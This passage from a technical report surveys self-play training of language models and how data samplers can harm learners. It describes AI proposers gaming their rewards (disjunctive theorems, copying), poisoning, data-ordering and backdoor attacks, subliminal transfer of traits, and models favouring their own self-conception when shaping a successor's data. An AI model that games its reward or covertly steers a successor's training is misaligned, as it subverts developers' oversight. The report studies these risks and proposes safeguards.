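The filter keeps questions on which the solver's answers only partly agree, in order to remove those that are too easy or too hard. It often drops sound questions within the solver's reach, because most answers to them agree. Ambiguous or self-contradictory questions tend to produce moderate agreement and pass, because different attempts follow different readings or ignore different conditions. The round-five figures imply that an invalid question was about 1.7 times as likely to pass as a valid one. The proposer's reward has the same bias, because it is highest when half of the answers agree.

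A further experiment tested whether invalid questions do any harm. One copy of the starting model trained on 766 valid questions and 507 invalid ones. A second copy trained on the same set after GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired the invalid questions, trying to keep their topic and difficulty the same. The final averages were 49.91 with the repaired questions and 46.54 with the originals, which is about where the model started. The repairs came from a stronger model and may have improved the questions in other ways, but the result is still good evidence that invalid questions were part of the problem.

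One remedy is to check validity before rewarding difficulty. In *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), the proposer must supply a reference answer with each problem, and a verifier checks the pair. The solver's failures count towards the proposer's reward only if the pair passes, so the proposer earns no reward for a problem that is hard because it is invalid. For general mathematics, the method uses a stronger outside model as the verifier throughout training.

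R-Quest, the method that *Questioning the Questions* introduces, instead teaches the solver to recognise invalid questions. In a short first stage, the solver trains on 1,943 of R-Zero's questions, which GPT-5.6-Sol has judged and, where possible, answered. The solver earns 1 for a right answer or for correctly replying "invalid", −0.5 for rejecting a valid question and usually 0 otherwise. If a question is invalid with probability p, rejecting it earns on average

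p − 0.5 × (1 − p)

A solver with no idea of the answer should therefore reject the question when p is above one third. A solver that is sure to answer a valid question correctly should reject it only when p is above 0.6.

In the main loop, the solver checks each new question nine times. If a share u of the replies is "invalid" and u is more than half, the proposer earns ½ − u, which is negative. Otherwise, the solver answers the question ten more times, and the proposer earns

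novelty × min(s, 1 − s)

Here s is the share of answers that match the most common answer, and novelty is 1 if the question passes a repetition test and 0 otherwise.

By round ten, R-Quest's solver rejected 86% of the invalid questions in a held-out set, compared with 10 to 26% for R-Zero's solvers over the ten rounds. Its balanced accuracy, the average of this figure and the share of valid questions it accepted, was 72.9%, so it must also have rejected about 40% of the valid ones. This does little harm if the proposer can easily write more, but it could matter if the rejected questions are mostly the hard ones. From round four onwards, GPT-5.6-Sol judged at least 94.5% of the proposer's questions to be valid. GPT-5.6-Sol also supplied the labels for the first stage, so the figure partly measures how well the solver learnt that model's standards.

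### The same question in other words

To penalise repetition, R-Zero groups the questions in each batch by BLEU, a measure of word overlap, and gives each question a penalty equal to its group's share of the batch. But a proposer can change a question's names, numbers and phrasing without changing what the solver has to do. In a sample of 200 filtered questions from round five, three types made up 59.5%. BLEU had split the largest type into 22 groups. If these had been equal in size, each question would have received 1/22 of the penalty it would have received in a single group.

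*Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) found the same narrowing by sorting questions into 128 topic clusters. One cluster held 951 of R-Zero's questions, nearly all polynomial-divisibility problems with the same structure. The trained proposer covered the topics less well than the model it started from.

*R-Diverse* (2026) points out a second weakness in the penalty. The penalty compares questions only within a batch, so a proposer can return to the questions that earned the most reward in earlier rounds, as long as it doesn't write too many of them in one batch. To fix this, R-Diverse has a model turn each question into a program that would solve it, then compares the programs, including those from earlier rounds.

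R-Quest asks a frozen copy of the starting model whether two questions are variations of the same exercise. Comparing every pair in a batch of 2,048 would take about two million judgements, so the method compares each question with eight others chosen at random and rejects it if any of them match. If a share p of the batch is of the same type, the chance of passing is about

(1 − p)⁸

This is 43% for a type that makes up 10% of the batch and 6% for one that makes up 30%, so common types lose most of their reward and rare types keep nearly all of it. In round five, the five largest types made up 24% of the training questions with R-Quest and 69% with R-Zero. But R-Quest's comparisons don't include earlier batches, so R-Diverse's second criticism also applies to it.

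More variety does not always help the solver. Using 16 comparisons per question instead of eight shrank the largest question types further, but the solver did worse. The stricter test may have ruled out harder versions of familiar questions, which the solver would also need.

In *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026), nearly all of the ordinary proposer's loss of variety happened between the first and second rounds. Measures of word overlap hardly changed, so they would not have revealed the problem. The paper's remedy blocks random parts of the vocabulary as the proposer writes, so that it can't settle on a fixed set of phrases. This made the questions more varied by every measure the researchers used. But ordinary training produced about twice as many valid questions per round, perhaps because simple, familiar questions pass the filters more easily. Counting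 only valid questions could therefore make a loss of variety look like progress.

### Ten rounds of R-Quest

With both checks, R-Quest averaged 51.92% on the seven mathematics benchmarks in round ten, its highest score of the run and 17.32 points above R-Zero in the same round. R-Quest scored higher in every round than R-Zero did in its best. The validity check contributed more to lasting gains than the novelty check. Without the validity check, the solver still collapsed in the later rounds, whereas without the novelty check its scores declined slightly and stayed above those of the untrained model. Continuing to train the solver to judge validity also helped. Over the first five rounds, a version with a frozen validity judge reached at most 49.93%, compared with 51.64% for the full method.

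Unlike R-Zero, R-Quest used labels from a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, in its first stage. Questions from that stage make up 10% of the solver's training data in every later round. The first stage raised the average only from 46.17% to 47.07%, so most of the gain came from the self-play that followed. But that self-play depended on a skill the solver had learnt from GPT-5.6-Sol's labels. A laboratory training the strongest model available would have to get such labels from people or from its own model.

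### Theorems that are hard for no good reason

A task can be valid and new but still useless. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in Lean, where a program checks every proof. They had a 7-billion-parameter model try to prove 3,323 theorems, with eight attempts at each per round. For every theorem still unproved, a proposer wrote a simpler, related one for the solver to practise on.

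When the proposer's reward depended only on the solve rate, over 80% of its theorems eventually had disjunctive conclusions ("A or B or C"), compared with fewer than 10% of the original theorems. The conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the usual length. A long disjunction is probably an easy way to get a moderate solve rate, since the solver has to find the one part it can prove. This proposer supplied far more solvable theorems than the full method did, but they helped the solver less with the original theorems.

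The full method, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS), adds a guide, which is a frozen copy of the starting model that scores each new theorem. The proposer earns

reward = solve-rate score × guide score

The solve-rate score is 1 − s, or zero if the solver never proves the theorem or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% of the batch. The guide score is

relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

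The guide rates relevance to the unproved theorem from 0 to 5 and complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and it sets redundancy to 1 if some premises are unnecessary. The score can't fall below zero, and a complexity of 3 or 4, as when the conclusion strings together unrelated alternatives, makes the whole score zero. Suppose the solver proves a new theorem in two of eight attempts, and the guide gives it 4 for relevance, 1 for complexity and 0 for redundancy. The proposer's reward before rescaling is then 0.75 × 6 = 4.5.

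SGS also discourages copying, because a copy of an unproved theorem will usually have a solve rate of zero and so earn no reward. *CompassPlay* used the same 3,323 theorems but started from ones the solver had already proved, which let near-copies earn reward.

To compare methods over long runs, Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of theorems proved at least once after C attempts:

share proved = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

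R₀ is the share at the start, C_mid sets when the curve rises, and B sets how steeply it rises. A is the asymptote, the share the curve approaches with unlimited attempts. SGS's asymptote was 7% higher than that of the best method that trained only on the original theorems. After 6.3 million attempts, the small model had proved more of the theorems than a related model with 671 billion parameters could in four attempts at each. This comparison is useful but unequal, because the small model had trained on these theorems for about 200 rounds.

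The guide accounts for only part of the gain. Without it, the asymptote was 65.5% instead of 67.1%. Refitting the curve to random halves of the data moved the asymptote by about 1.1%, so the gap is not much larger than the uncertainty, although SGS with the guide was ahead throughout training. Starting from unproved theorems seems to have mattered more. Training with a proposer that had neither the guide nor a theorem to start from did no better than training on the original theorems alone. A frozen proposer helped, but less than a trained one without a guide, because the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem the frozen proposer wrote.

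The solver can also halt the loop. Bailey and colleagues tried training it with CISPO, which, like GRPO, compares attempts at the same problem. The solver quickly began writing almost the same proof on every attempt at a theorem, so it proved most theorems either every time or never. The proposer gets no reward for either kind of theorem, so it stopped learning. SGS avoids this by training the solver only on its correct proofs of theorems with a solve rate of at most one half. CISPO might still work with an added reward for variety or a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

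### When the solver agrees on a wrong answer

Lean rejects a wrong proof however often the solver writes it, but a majority vote accepts a wrong answer if the solver gives it most often. R-Zero and R-Quest started with similar majority-vote accuracy. By the tenth round, the majority answer was right for only 2.06% of the valid questions the researchers sampled from R-Zero, compared with 54.69% for R-Quest. R-Zero's solver was therefore learning wrong answers to nearly all of its valid questions.

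*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how wrong majority votes reinforce themselves. Suppose that 6 of 16 attempts give the same wrong answer, 5 give the right one and the rest are scattered. The wrong answer becomes the label, so only the six attempts that gave it earn a reward. After the update, that answer is more common and wins the next vote by a larger margin. The paper found that wrong majorities are much more common on hard questions, which are the ones a proposer has most reason to write. To counter this, it gives more weight in the vote to answers that pass a check with an outside tool.

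*When Self-Belief Misleads* provides direct evidence that the wrong labels cause the decline. It compared training on majority labels with training on the same labels after removing the wrong ones. The first model improved briefly and then deteriorated rapidly, while the second stayed stable. The accuracy of the majority labels had been falling before the collapse. Removing every wrong label requires knowing the right answers, so this filtering can't serve as a remedy by itself.

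In extreme cases, the model gives the same answer to every problem. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) explains how this can happen. Some changes to a model affect only one problem, while others, such as a general preference for the answer 0, affect all of them. With 1,000 problems, a change that affects only one is reinforced by one majority vote, while a change that affects them all can be reinforced by all 1,000 votes. This may be why an earlier experiment was stable with up to 128 problems but not with 512 or more. In the paper's own experiments, removing the shared direction of change prevented collapse, and restoring it caused collapse. Models that were confident at the start never collapsed, even in much longer training.

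### Putting a gate before the training data

To guard against such label errors, a developer could improve the reward or control which tasks the solver trains on. *Survive or Collapse* tested both with a version of Absolute Zero in which the solver predicts the output of short Python programs. To control the tasks, it used a data gate that runs each program twice and admits it only if both runs finish and give the same output. With the gate off, anything in the right format is admitted.

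The solver's reward was based on either the program's true output or agreement, the share of its 16 answers that matched. The proposer received a higher reward when the solver failed, with failure judged against either the true output or the output the proposer had claimed. The researchers repeated the experiment in a tiny language with 15 operators, where every result is a single integer. Before training, accuracy was about 0.14 on Python and 0.53 on the tiny language.

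| Gate | Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Python | Tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | True output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | True output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Own claim | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Own claim | True output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | True output | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Own claim | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

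On Python, every run with the gate learnt, even when the solver never saw a true answer, while every run without it ended with accuracy near zero. Without the gate, solvers rewarded for agreement settled on answers that all 16 attempts shared, whether or not they were right. After about 200 steps, their reward was close to 1 and their accuracy close to 0. Solvers rewarded for matching the true output failed because the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on chance or on side effects, such as the order in which Python lists a set. The "true" output was then just the result of one run, and the solver couldn't learn to predict it.

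With the gate off and the solver rewarded for agreement, a better-informed proposer sped up the collapse. *Survive or Collapse* calls this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. A proposer rewarded using true outputs writes cleaner, better-structured programs. The solver's answers can converge quickly on such programs, and the agreement reward favors convergence whether or not the answers are right. Good tasks therefore speed up whatever the solver's reward encourages. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Both Python runs ended near zero and differed only in how fast they got there. In the tiny language, the solver paired with the better-informed proposer finished with the higher accuracy, 0.38 against 0.18.

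The tiny language also weakens the paper's broader claim that gates matter more than rewards. With the gate off, the choice of reward decided whether solvers in that language collapsed. Those with a true-output reward scored 0.50 and 0.58, within sampling error of the starting accuracy, while those with an agreement reward fell well below it. *Survive or Collapse* argues that the language itself acts as a gate, because it can't produce ambiguous outputs. That is fair, but it means the solver needs a definite right answer, and a filter is only one way to guarantee one. When every answer is definite, a correct reward is enough to prevent collapse. Python doesn't guarantee definite answers, so it needs the gate before a correct reward can work.

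The gate also depends on ground truth, because it works by running the program, just as the true-output reward does. R-Zero's word problems can't be executed, so these results don't show that some other filter would protect R-Zero. Its agreement filter was also a gate, and it let through the wrong questions.

A gate can let through some bad programs before accuracy suffers. The researchers gave the solver an agreement reward and let through a fixed share of the programs that should have failed. When that share was 5%, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on the output-prediction test fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 at 20%, but it was 0.004 at 40%. Even at 40%, a broader average that included other kinds of task still looked good. The training gap therefore gives a much earlier warning than a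 general benchmark.

Stability doesn't guarantee continued progress, either. Late in training with a strict gate, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks were both valid and of suitable difficulty. The solver kept improving for a while by training on old tasks, then stopped. Loosening the gate did not help, so new material would have to come from another source.

### Questions built from known facts

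A knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, can supply new material. *Knowledge-Graph Paths as Intermediate Supervision for Self-Evolving Search Agents* adds a knowledge graph to Search Self-Play (SSP), in which the proposer receives only an answer and has to search for a question that leads to it. Early in training, 8.3% of SSP's questions were well formed and answerable.

With the knowledge graph, the proposer also receives a chain of facts that ends at the answer, for example from Einstein to ETH Zurich to Zurich to Switzerland to Bern. It has to turn this chain into a question. After training, 61.8% of its questions passed the validity check, compared with 55.4% for SSP.

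The effect on the solver was small. On one 8-billion-parameter model, the average over seven benchmarks was 54.9 with SSP and 55.2 with the chains of facts. SSP already discards invalid questions before the solver sees them, so the main benefit of better questions may be that fewer are discarded. The average rose to 56.1 when the solver also earned partial credit for wrong answers whose reasoning named things along the chain. This credit could reward a solver for mentioning likely names without using them, but it is worth at most 0.3, compared with 1 for a right answer.

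The method takes its facts from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, and uses an outside language model to pick the chains, so it inherits errors from both and suits factual questions better than open-ended tasks. The proposer that Sun and colleagues train sees only the shape of the chain and the real names at its start, with placeholders for everything else.

### When self-play can keep growing

In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) study when such a loop could keep expanding. They treat all theorems as points in an infinite graph, where a line joins two theorems if any solver of the kind they consider would have similar success rates on both. In each round, the solver trains on theorems with known proofs until its success rate is at least p on nearly all of them. The proposer then moves from each theorem to a random neighbour. The solver's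 success rate on a neighbour is at least p/2, so it can find a proof in a reasonable number of attempts, and the neighbour is added to the next round's training data.

Whether this leads anywhere new depends on how well connected the graph is. Suppose that for any finite set of theorems, at least a share 1/κ of the line-ends at those theorems belong to lines that lead out of the set. If the solver fails to learn at most a share ε of its training theorems, and ε is below 1/(2κ²), the number of theorems it can prove after t rounds is at least a constant times

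((1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²)))^(2t)

With κ = 2 and ε = 0.05, this lower bound grows by about 18% per round and doubles roughly every four rounds.

The number of theorems can grow without the solver learning much, for instance if they are all longer and longer sums. Chen and Li therefore also count the theorems within a few steps of those the solver can prove. This number grows slowly when the graph consists of dense clusters with few links between them. If each theorem is linked to 999 others in its own cluster and 5 outside it, a proposer that picks neighbours at random leaves the cluster on only 0.5% of its steps. Their improved proposer favours neighbours from which short random walks lead to different places. In this example, it would leave the cluster on roughly five steps in six.

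The theory explains how a proposer can get stuck on one type of problem, but it doesn't cover most of the failures described above. Its proposer follows a fixed rule and has no reward to exploit, and its proof checker is perfect, so a false consensus can't form. The hardest assumption to satisfy is probably that the proposer can always find neighbours of similar difficulty, since very hard theorems are often hard because nobody knows what the intermediate steps would be. Chen and Li report no experiments.

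### What each remedy trusts

Every remedy has to get its information about good tasks from somewhere, and errors in that source will pass into the training data.

| Remedy | What it trusts | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| R-Zero's agreement filter | The solver's own answers | Ambiguous questions and popular mistakes |
| Vocabulary dropout | No judge at all | Invalid questions, unless another check removes them |
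| R-Quest | A stronger model's labels, then the solver and a frozen copy of the starting model | Flaws missing from the labels, and repeats from earlier batches |
| SGS | The proof checker and the guide's scoring rules | Useless theorems of a kind the rules don't describe |
| Running each program twice | The Python interpreter | Programs with a definite output but nothing to teach |
| Knowledge graph | Wikidata and the model that picks the chains | Wrong or outdated facts |

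SGS relies on people to write its scoring rules. During a long trial run, Bailey and colleagues read the proposer's theorems and noted what was wrong with them. They then wrote rules that instruct the guide to give theorems with those flaws lower scores. The guide can apply these rules to millions of theorems, but the rules may miss a new kind of useless theorem until someone reads the proposer's output again.

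The remedies in the table can also be combined. If the company trains its assistant on programming tasks, it should run every program before admitting it, then check for repetition with a method like R-Quest's. For math word problems, it could add 200 problems with known answers to each round, choosing ones similar to the proposer's, and compare how often the solver's answers agree with each other to how often the majority answer is correct. The measured accuracy would usually be within about seven percentage points of the true figure, which is precise enough to detect a gap like the one that opened at a 5% leak while there is still time to stop training.

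## Can a sampler mislead the learner with valid examples?

A task can pass every check in the previous section and still do harm, because the sampler's choice of examples can itself be harmful. A sampler that looks for disagreements between the learner and the labeller will also find the labeller's mistakes. An attacker who controls the pool, or only the order of training, can damage the learner without changing any labels. A large set of harmless examples can also give the learner a trait that isn't mentioned in any of them.

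### When the labeller is wrong

Suppose each example has a yes-or-no label with a right answer. The learner errs on 1% of examples, the labeller errs on 5%, and their errors are independent. They disagree exactly when one of them is wrong:

learner wrong, labeller right: 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095

learner right, labeller wrong: 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495

In 10,000 examples, that makes 590 disagreements, and the labeller is wrong in 495 of them, or 84%. A learner that trains on these labels as corrections will mostly learn mistakes, although only 5% of the labeller's answers are wrong overall. On another 5 examples, the learner and the labeller agree on a wrong answer, so the sampler does not detect the errors.

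The share depends on how good the learner already is. The labeller errs on 5% of examples in every row of this table.

| Learner's error rate | Examples on which they disagree | Disagreements that are the labeller's fault |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 17% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 50% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 84% |
| 0.1% | 5.1% | 98% |

A sampler that worked well early in training can become harmful later, even if neither the sampler nor the labeller has changed. Adv-RM's assumed labels carry the same risk, except that a second reward model takes the place of the labeller.

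Real datasets show the same pattern. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images that models tend to get wrong. For the five most accurate models, 42 to 48% of the errors were on images that other checks had flagged as mislabelled. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) audited HH-RLHF, a public set of human preferences. A language model judged the human label wrong in 31.5% of the comparisons that the audit flagged and 18.4% of random ones. These judgments depend heavily on which model makes them, though. Two other models both agreed on only 38 of the 191 errors that the first model confirmed.

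### Asking again, and answering "unsure"

One remedy is to have two more people label each of the 590 disagreements. If we keep the examples on which most of the three labellers contradict the learner, about 143 remain, and the labellers are wrong on a third of them. It works much better to keep only the examples on which all three contradict the learner. About 87 remain, and the labellers are wrong on roughly one. This takes 1,180 extra labels and discards 9 of the learner's 95 real errors. *Adversarial NLI* (2019), a dataset whose contributors wrote examples to fool a language model, similarly counted an error as verified only once other annotators had confirmed the label.

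All this assumes that labellers make different mistakes. If a fifth of their mistakes come from a misconception they all share, 99 of those mistakes remain however many labellers vote, and they outnumber the learner's real errors. Language models used as labellers may be especially prone to this. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 64 to 74% of the time, compared with 26 to 27% when the researchers shuffled the questions.

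The learner can also pick up errors in its training labels. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) describes a collection of 400,000 scanned documents with label errors so frequent and consistent that a model trained on the collection learns to repeat them. Because the model confidently predicts the wrong labels, a search for disagreements between its predictions and the labels misses these errors, and only human review can establish the error rate.

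Letting labellers answer "unsure" reduces their errors, but they can still be at fault in just over half of the remaining disagreements with the learner. If they answer "unsure" on 80% of the examples they would otherwise get wrong and on 5% of those they would get right, the original 590 disagreements fall to 189, of which 99 are labeller errors and 90 are learner errors. The sampler should get no reward for an "unsure" answer, or it will learn to write questions that nobody can settle.

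For preference labels, the company needs to separate "I can't tell" from "these are equally good". The second answer is a usable label, because it trains the reward model to give both responses the same score. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) finds near-equal pairs among the suspicious items in benchmarks, but says they may still be usable for training, where the noise averages out over many examples. A sampler that selects for disagreement prevents this averaging, because it keeps the votes that happened to go against the learner.

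Software can do some of the checking. The method in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) searches a model's training data for wrong labels, and 93% of the labels it flagged were wrong. But it misses most wrong labels that mix up easily confused classes, and a sampler that relies on uncertainty will choose many examples from those classes.

### Planted examples and reordered data

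An attacker who knows how a sampler chooses examples can plant ones it is likely to select. *Adversarial Learning* (Miller, Hu and colleagues, 2017) reviews a 2014 attack on a classifier that requests labels for the examples nearest its decision boundary. The attacker added unlabelled examples near that boundary, chosen to lower accuracy as much as possible once labelled. The 2014 attack seems to have relied on some wrong labels. Miller and colleagues showed that planted examples can harm the classifier even when the labeller follows the best possible rule.

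On simple two-dimensional data, the damage lasted for about 15 queries and then faded. The attack delayed learning for much longer when the task was to tell handwritten 5s from 6s. Always choosing the most uncertain example was the best strategy without an attack and the worst with one. The experiment was small, and its attacker knew the learner's data and current boundary. A program labelled the planted images, including some that showed two overlapping digits. People with an "unsure" button would have rejected some of these. The company should still take the risk seriously, because anyone who uses the assistant can add to the pool of logged conversations.

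Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, went further and left the dataset alone. Their attacker controls only how the training software arranges the data. To see why this matters, consider a learner with parameters θ that takes one step of size η on batch 1 and then one on batch 2. For small steps, it ends up at about

θ − η(g₁ + g₂) + η²H₂g₁

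Here g₁ and g₂ are the two batches' gradients at the start, and H₂ describes how the second gradient changes as the parameters move. Swapping the batches doesn't change the middle term but turns the last one into η²H₁g₂. These small differences have no consistent direction when the order is random, but an attacker can order the batches so that the differences add up over thousands of steps.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, ordinary training gave 90.5% accuracy. When the attacker changed only the order of the batches, accuracy fell to between 78 and 80%. When the attacker also regrouped the images into new batches, it fell to about the level of guessing. The attack did less damage to a classifier of news articles. Reordering the batches made almost no difference, and regrouping the articles lowered accuracy from 90.9% to between 56.5 and 89.2%, depending on the arrangement.

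This was a deliberate attack, but two of the four arrangements sort the examples by the learner's loss, from easy to hard or from hard to easy. A sampler built for a legitimate purpose could do the same. Shuffling the chosen examples before training, with software that the sampler can't influence, removes most of this risk and adds almost no overhead.

Shumailov and colleagues also used unaltered images with correct labels to plant a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes the classifier give the answer the attacker wants. They looked for unaltered images whose combined gradient resembled that of doctored ones. The pattern worked 91% of the time when the attacker could see the model and 68% when the attacker could not, compared with 99% for doctored images. The harm came from both which images the learner saw and when it saw them.

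### Traits that pass through numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pass on a trait without anyone looking for suitable gradients. They called this subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loves owls, then had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student often started naming the owl as its favourite animal.

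More complex traits can also pass from teacher to student. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to count letters, then trained a student on 11,000 of its answers to unrelated instructions. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. In another experiment, they steered a teacher to cheat at a computer chess game. A student trained on the teacher's number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% before training. Students whose teachers had not been steered towards cheating tried to cheat in at most 7.3% of games. Some of these experiments, including the chess one, gave the student the teacher's probabilities for each token, which carry more information than the text alone.

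In the original experiments, the preference for owls passed from one model to another only when both came from the same starting model. The transfer can also depend on context. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a student under a particular opening instruction. The student named the wolf in 97.9% of its answers with that instruction and 13.0% with no opening instruction, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model.

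*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) corrected Nief and colleagues' conclusion that the effect comes from low-rank adapters, which train a small set of added parameters and leave the original ones fixed. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a student with the smallest adapter named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its parameters trained. With 500,000 lists, full training also passed on the preference strongly. Methods that keep a model close to its starting point strengthened the effect too, so developers can't rely on them to prevent it.

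### Choosing a subset of ordinary data

In these experiments, the teacher writes the data. A pool-based sampler only chooses data, so it has less opportunity to pass anything on to the learner. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether choosing alone can pass on a preference. A neutral student wrote five number lists for each prompt. A judge with the same starting model then picked the lists that an instruction to love cats made most and least likely, relative to a neutral instruction. After the student was trained to prefer the most likely list to the least likely one, its preference for cats was 5.5 points higher than in a control. With the two lists swapped, it was 7.9 points lower. The result for lions was also clear, but the one for pandas was weak.

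Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, did the same with an ordinary preference dataset. Their method, logit-linear selection, keeps the existing labels and scores each pair by

(lead of the preferred response with the instruction) − (lead without it)

The lead is the difference between the log-probabilities that a model gives to the preferred and rejected responses. If an instruction to answer in Spanish raises the lead from 2.0 to 2.1, the pair scores 0.1. The student trains on the highest-scoring pairs without the instruction. In one case, the student began to answer in Spanish, although the dataset contained no Spanish. Students trained on other subsets acquired a favourite animal or the persona of an evil ruler. Syla and Li (2026) add in lecture notes on this work that the researchers first removed examples directly related to the target behaviour.

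A sampler can mislead the learner with valid examples because weak effects add up. Suppose each example pushes the learner 0.01 units towards or away from a trait. In 10,000 random examples, the pushes mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 0.01 × √10,000 = 1 in either direction. If a sampler picks 10,000 examples that all push the same way, the total is 100. No single example looks suspicious, because each push is tiny.

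Unlike the owl experiment, this method also works on students from other model families, so using a sampler with a different starting model from the learner's is only a partial defence. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that 25,000 pairs chosen this way from 740,000 made students more sycophantic or more misaligned than random pairs did.

The company's sampler would have less control, because it chooses pairs before people label them. If it guesses people's choices correctly 75% of the time, a quarter of its pairs will train the model in the wrong direction, and the net effect will be half as strong as if every guess were right. It would also have only 1,000 pairs to work with. But a small set can be enough to weaken behaviour that training has only recently put in place. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) started with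 a version of Llama 2 that gave a fully harmful answer to none of 520 harmful requests. It gave fully harmful answers to 13% of them after fine-tuning on 100 random harmless examples, and to 71% when the 100 harmless examples were instead chosen for their similarity to harmful ones.

He and colleagues chose those examples deliberately, but the 13% came from ordinary training. Many of the chosen examples were lists or mathematics questions, and random mathematics questions did more damage than random examples from general datasets. A sampler rewarded for progress in mathematics might therefore weaken a model's refusals by accident. Selection can also protect refusals. In *DataShield* (2026), models trained on the 1,000 examples that scored lowest for this kind of damage were safer than before that training.

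A judge's scores can also pass a trait to a student. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used GRPO to train students to write made-up syllables or numbers, with rewards from a judge model that had a favourite animal. The students picked up the judge's preference in 17 of 48 variants of the experiment. The effects were small, and Kim and Choi detected none with judges from another model family.

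### Has a sampler pursued ends of its own?

None of these experiments shows a sampler steering a learner toward a goal of its own. In the attacks and the studies of hidden traits, researchers chose the target and designed the selection to reach it. Trained samplers do exploit their rewards, as CompassPlay's proposer did when it copied theorems. But the proposer was rewarded immediately for copying, and it could do this without aiming to influence the solver's later behavior.

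The closest evidence comes from Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*. They fine-tuned five open models to identify with different things, such as their parameters, goals or model family, using text that expressed no preferences. The models then read a scenario in which they were preparing a successor's training data. The data contained six equal groups of examples, each teaching a different self-conception, and the models could keep the groups equal or raise one to half of the total. They raised the group that matched their own self-conception in 67 to 88% of responses.

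These were multiple-choice answers about an imagined situation, and no model selected any real data. They show that training can give a model a preference about a successor without ever mentioning one, but not that the model would act on that preference.

However, a sampler can pass on its traits without such a preference. In R-Zero and SOAR, the proposer and the solver start as copies of the same model, and subliminal learning is strongest between such copies. In the subliminal learning experiments, researchers deliberately made the teachers' traits strong, so it is an open question whether an ordinary proposer passes on its weaker traits.

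### Limiting the sampler's influence

The most useful safeguard is the labelled test set of 100 random pairs suggested in the first section, as long as the sampler never sees them and its reward doesn't depend on them. They would measure the reward model's accuracy to within about nine percentage points, which is enough to detect serious damage. If labellers err on 5% of the pairs, however, a learner that is right 99% of the time will appear to be right only 94% of the time, and a learner that has picked up the labellers' mistakes may look better than it is. Labelling each pair three times and taking the majority raises the first learner's apparent accuracy to 98%.

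A test set of ordinary comparisons won't reveal a preference for owls or a weaker tendency to refuse. To find side effects, the company could train one assistant on chosen examples and another on the same number of random ones, then compare them on matters unrelated to the sampler's goal. Feng and colleagues recommend both asking about a trait directly and looking for it in answers to everyday questions, since many of their students mentioned the animal there but not when asked for a favourite.

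The company can also reserve a fixed share of each batch for random examples. Miller and colleagues tested a similar mixture, in which the learner sometimes chose by expected improvement instead of uncertainty. The mixture resisted the attack much better and did only slightly worse when there was no attack. A random share also caps importance weights. If 20% of picks are random, no example's weight can exceed 5. But random examples only dilute a hidden influence, because the other 80% can still all push the learner in the same direction.

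A cap on selection pressure limits how far the sampler's choices can depart from the pool. In each round, the company could draw 300 pairs at random and let the sampler choose 100 of them. On average, any type of pair's share of the batch can then be at most three times its share of the pool. If people would mislabel 5% of the pool, at most about 15% of the chosen labels will be wrong, compared with 84% in the worked example. The cap also limits useful rare cases, so a kind of error found in 1% of the pool can fill at most 3% of the batch. Gu and colleagues' curator already works under an eightfold cap, because it picks 256 problems from 2,048 random candidates.

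The cap is less effective against hidden traits. If the examples' influence towards a trait follows a bell curve, the top third average 1.1 standard deviations more influence than a typical example, compared with 3.0 for the top 1,000 of 300,000. The cap therefore removes a little under two thirds of this extra influence.

Finally, the company should log which candidates the sampler saw, how it scored them, which it chose and with what probability, what the labellers answered and in what order the learner trained. Reading individual entries won't be enough to find a problem, since each may look harmless. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects* searches for an instruction that would explain the whole set, and the instructions it recovered reflected the planted traits. The log should also include the training settings, because Feng and colleagues found that the same data can pass on a trait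 strongly under some settings and hardly at all under others. If the assistant later behaves strangely, the company can use the log to retrain it without the suspect batches and see whether the behaviour disappears.

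## Do chosen examples beat random ones?

Random selection uses fewer resources than any other alternative to a sampler. It needs no scores, it can't drift towards unanswerable questions, and its labels can also be used to measure the learner's accuracy. A sampler is worth having only if it beats random selection by enough to justify the extra resources it uses.

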